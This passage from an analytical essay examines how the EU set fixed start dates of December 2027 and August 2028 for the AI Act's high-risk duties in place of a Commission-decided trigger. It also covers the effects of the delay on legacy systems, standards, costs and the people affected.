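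Critics also objected to the Commission's discretion. CADE noted that even after the omnibus became law, the Commission could decide to start the countdown to the high-risk duties sooner. The Commission answered that it would have no mandate to set the date. It would only confirm that enough support for compliance existed, and the law would then determine the date. For the same reason, it saw no need for a delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block, or an implementing act, which normally goes through a committee of member states.

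The distinction is formally correct, but the Commission would in effect have chosen the date by choosing when to make the decision. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. If it had contained the trigger, the Commission could have started the Annex III duties on any day from late January to 2 December 2027. The proposal also did not oblige the Commission to act once the standards were ready, so a Commission under pressure from industry could have delayed the decision. Neither Parliament nor the member states would have had a way under the proposal to force one.

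Making the start of a law depend on private bodies' work creates a further difficulty. Parliament and Council can set a deadline for the Commission or a member state, but CEN and CENELEC may refuse a standardisation request and had already missed two deadlines. The proposal limited this dependence by setting latest start dates that applied whether or not the standards were ready, and by letting the Commission use guidelines or common specifications instead. The standards bodies could therefore have delayed the duties by some months but not blocked them.

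The link might also have rewarded slow work. Some of the experts in JTC 21 work for companies that would have to comply, and under the trigger a late draft could have postponed their employers' duties until December 2027. The incentive was weaker than it looks, because a company that held up the standards would have reached the latest start date without a presumption of conformity, and the Commission might have started the duties earlier on the basis of guidelines. The drafts were also well behind schedule before anyone proposed the link. In its December 2025 newsletter, ETUC said it did not expect the package to affect the standards work significantly.

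## The fixed dates adopted in 2026 and the dispute over postponement

Parliament and the Council accepted the Commission's case for a delay, but they removed the Commission decision that could have started the high-risk duties earlier and kept only the proposal's two latest start dates. The duties will therefore begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, whether or not the standards are ready.

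### How the fixed dates became law

In the Council, where national governments negotiate, Bulgaria said a longer timetable was necessary, in comments circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). The method of postponement was more controversial, and several member states thought the Commission's power to start the duties early created legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*.

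By February 2026 the Council presidency had put fixed dates into its second compromise text. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed but wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the duties began. Finland opposed adding new bans to the package because any delay in the talks would push adoption closer to August 2026.

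The Council agreed its position on 13 March. Parliament's two lead committees adopted their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Niestadt (2026) noted in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the report matched the Council's preference for fixed dates. The full Parliament approved the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, press release).

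Parliament gave its reasons in another press release, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, saying that key standards might not be ready by 2 August 2026 and that fixed dates would make the timetable predictable. Arba Kokalari, who led the work for the internal market committee, said that companies needed clarity on whether they were high-risk. With a fixed date, a company knows when the duties start, but it still needs the Commission's guidelines on classification to judge whether those duties apply to it.

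The first attempt at a deal failed in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council had entered the talks with the same two dates for the start of the high-risk duties, so the dates are unlikely to have been the obstacle. They reached a deal on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

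| Systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The narrow margin was foreseeable. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, warned on the day of the proposal that the original duties might start and then stop a few months later if the talks overran. Caroli, who had worked on Parliament's side of the negotiations over the original Act, thought the Commission should have proposed a separate amendment to the dates, which could have passed in as little as a couple of months. Companies might then have known early in 2026 whether they had to comply that August, rather than waiting until May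 for a political agreement.

The regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It removes machinery from most of the Act's direct scope, relaxes the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, simplifies paperwork for smaller companies and expands the AI Office's powers.

### If the standards are still missing

Parliament and Council justified the delay in recital 40 on the grounds that standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as was the establishment of national authorities. They considered that keeping the August 2026 date would have jeopardised the effective start of the duties and risked raising costs significantly.

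Missing standards are therefore a reason for the delay, but they cannot extend it, because Article 113 sets the start dates without conditions. If there is still no risk management standard on 2 December 2027, the maker of the job-ranking tool will need a risk management system anyway and will have to explain in its technical file how that system satisfies Article 9. A face recognition company will need a notified body. Postponing the duties again would require another amending law.

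Recital 40 also calls on the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", partly to avoid further delays. The recital gives no date and creates no enforceable duty by itself, but the articles set deadlines for some of the guidance. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product laws by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I duties start. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start, whereas Denmark wanted six months' notice.

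Parliament and Council also tried to ease the shortage of assessors. A body already approved to check products such as medical devices may also check them against the AI Act's requirements if the authorities have examined its competence and independence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin.

### Systems already on the market

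The adopted law keeps the exemption for systems already on the market whose design does not change significantly. Recital 39 clarifies that the exemption depends on the date when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale or into use.

If the maker of the job-ranking tool sells it to one employer in November 2027, it can sell the same design to hundreds of others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

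The delay therefore has effects that last well beyond December 2027. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, raised this problem in January 2026. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) noted that moving the cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027 would let more products qualify as "legacy" systems. In 2021, when the Act was first proposed, both bodies had already objected to exempting existing systems.

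The number of products that stay exempt will depend on how often providers redesign them. AI products change quickly, so many should come under the rules. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid substantial redesigns, even those that would make their products fairer.

### The new request for combined standards

Makers of diagnostic software have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. A new subparagraph of Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies in that position comply with both sets of rules. These should include harmonised standards where appropriate.

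The subparagraph requires the Commission only to make the request and sets no delivery date. CEN and CENELEC may still refuse the request. Under recital 21, the new documents should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under the AI Act and the product laws. So far, EN 18286 is the only standard cited under the AI Act.

The combined standards are therefore unlikely to be ready when the Annex I duties start. At CEN-CENELEC's average pace for 2024, they would be ready between 2031 and 2032 even if the Commission had begun preparing the request on the day the regulation entered into force. A technical report could be ready sooner, but following it would not give the software maker a presumption of conformity.

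### Cost and legal certainty

The German AI Association welcomed the omnibus in March 2026 as a correction to rules that had disproportionately burdened start-ups and smaller companies. It cited the Commission's forecast of savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of the problem's scale. The figure is poor evidence for the delay itself, because the omnibus also included permanent cuts in paperwork. A later start date mostly postpones the cost of compliance. It reduces that cost only if standards make compliance cheaper in the meantime, or if a product reaches the market early enough to be exempt.

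Industry also argued that it could not plan around the Commission's trigger. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked in its *Position Paper on the AI Omnibus* (2026) for the latest start dates to become the fixed dates, as did the German association. CCIA Europe also wanted the law to make clear that systems sold before the new dates would benefit from the extension. Parliament and Council granted both requests.

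The original dates were also fixed, and legislators moved one of them a week before it took effect. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money on compliance work that their competitors could now postpone, which supports the NGOs' warning that a delay would discourage such investment. The new dates will help companies plan only if companies trust them, and another missed deadline for the standards in 2027 would reduce that trust.

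### People affected in the meantime

Consumer groups were more concerned about the people on whom companies use these systems. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch said that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased AI model without knowing it. He was criticising the Commission's wider plans for data use as well as the delay, but his example applies to the delay too. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness fall under Annex III, so their providers will have no duty under Chapter III to look for bias until December 2027.

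Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply during the delay, as its supporters can point out, but those laws are hard to use for someone who does not suspect discrimination. The high-risk duties would make the provider look for bias before selling the system. A rejected borrower also cannot use the AI Act's own right to an explanation until the delay ends.

Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The German AI Association's position is evidence against that, at least for the delay. Small companies have fewer lawyers and engineers to work out what Article 9 requires without a standard, so they may gain more from waiting than large ones.

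The data protection authorities (the EDPB and EDPS) accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control, but said they were "sincerely concerned" about its effect on fundamental rights. They asked Parliament and Council to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible.

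Parliament and Council did not start the transparency duties earlier than the others, although there was a good case for doing so. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them. But it does need to know whether the software is high-risk, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on that question. An earlier start would have worked well for obvious cases such as the ranking tool, but less well for systems whose status was unclear.

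### Whether more time fixes the law

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the delay on different grounds. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), Raposo argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its main faults lie in its design, so extra time does not fix them. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

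Two of Raposo's examples directly concern the standards. First, the standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits a hospital may be almost useless to a school. Second, products covered by several EU laws need assessors qualified under all of them, and such assessors are scarce. The regulation simplifies the procedure, but this will help little if there are too few assessors.

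The objection about waiting is the weaker part of the case, because extra time does help for some subjects. The Commission cited EN 18286 six weeks after the essay appeared, and some of the other drafts could plausibly follow before December 2027.

The objection about breadth is harder to answer because the main accuracy draft covers only computer vision. This suggests that JTC 21 has not found a single method that suits every kind of system. The combined standards under Article 40(2) could eventually fill some of the gaps for regulated products, but not for the job-ranking tool, which no Annex I law covers.

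Raposo and the consumer groups criticised the omnibus for different reasons. BEUC thought it gave away too much protection, while Raposo thought it did too little to make the rules workable. Starting the duties on time would have addressed only BEUC's complaint.

### Starting on time without standards

Standards are voluntary, so Parliament and Council could have kept the original dates. Caroli made the same legal point, but thought the member states' delays were an even more important factor than the late standards, because the Act can apply without standards but needs national authorities to enforce it.

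Makers of most Annex III systems could have complied even without an authority in place. The maker of the job-ranking tool assesses its own product, so it could have tested for bias and completed its technical file by August 2026. Some companies would have done the work badly or not at all if no authority could check it. But they would still have had a legal duty to do it, and an authority set up later could have asked to see the file.

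Biometric companies would have been in a much worse position, because a face recognition company that needs a notified body and cannot find one is not allowed to put a new system on the market. A narrower law could have postponed the duties for biometric systems alone and let the other Annex III duties start on time. The Annex I duties were already due to start a year later.

The Commission's main argument against starting on time was about cost, and it offered little evidence for it. Parliament and Council added in recital 40 that standards and guidance reduce the risk of member states applying the rules differently. Standards would narrow such differences, but some would remain after December 2027.

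Some businesses had suggested applying the rules on time but without penalties for the first year. This would have given companies room to make mistakes while the standards were unfinished. It would also have kept the August 2026 cut-off for existing systems, so a ranking tool first sold in 2027 would have had to comply from the start.

### Writing common specifications instead

The Commission could also have written the missing technical rules itself, as common specifications, but its officials had told lawmakers they were not considering this. Common specifications would have given providers a presumption of conformity and let face recognition companies assess their own systems. The guidelines the Commission planned instead would not have these effects.

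This weakens one of the reasons given for the delay. Recital 40 cites the late arrival of both standards and common specifications, but only the Commission can adopt common specifications. Although the standards bodies were responsible for missing their deadlines, the lack of a substitute was partly the Commission's choice.

Common specifications might not have been quicker. The Commission would have faced the same lack of settled practice on bias and fundamental rights, and it would have needed many of the experts already working on the JTC 21 drafts. The required consultation and committee procedure would have taken more time, and companies might have had to adapt twice, first to the specifications and then to the standards that replaced them.

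A full set of specifications would have been a poor use of scarce expertise in 2025. A few on the slowest subjects, such as bias and datasets, would be easier to justify, and the Commission still has time to write them before December 2027. It may legally do so only if it does not expect to cite a standard within a reasonable period. That condition will be easier to meet for any draft still far from publication when the standardisation request expires in February 2027.
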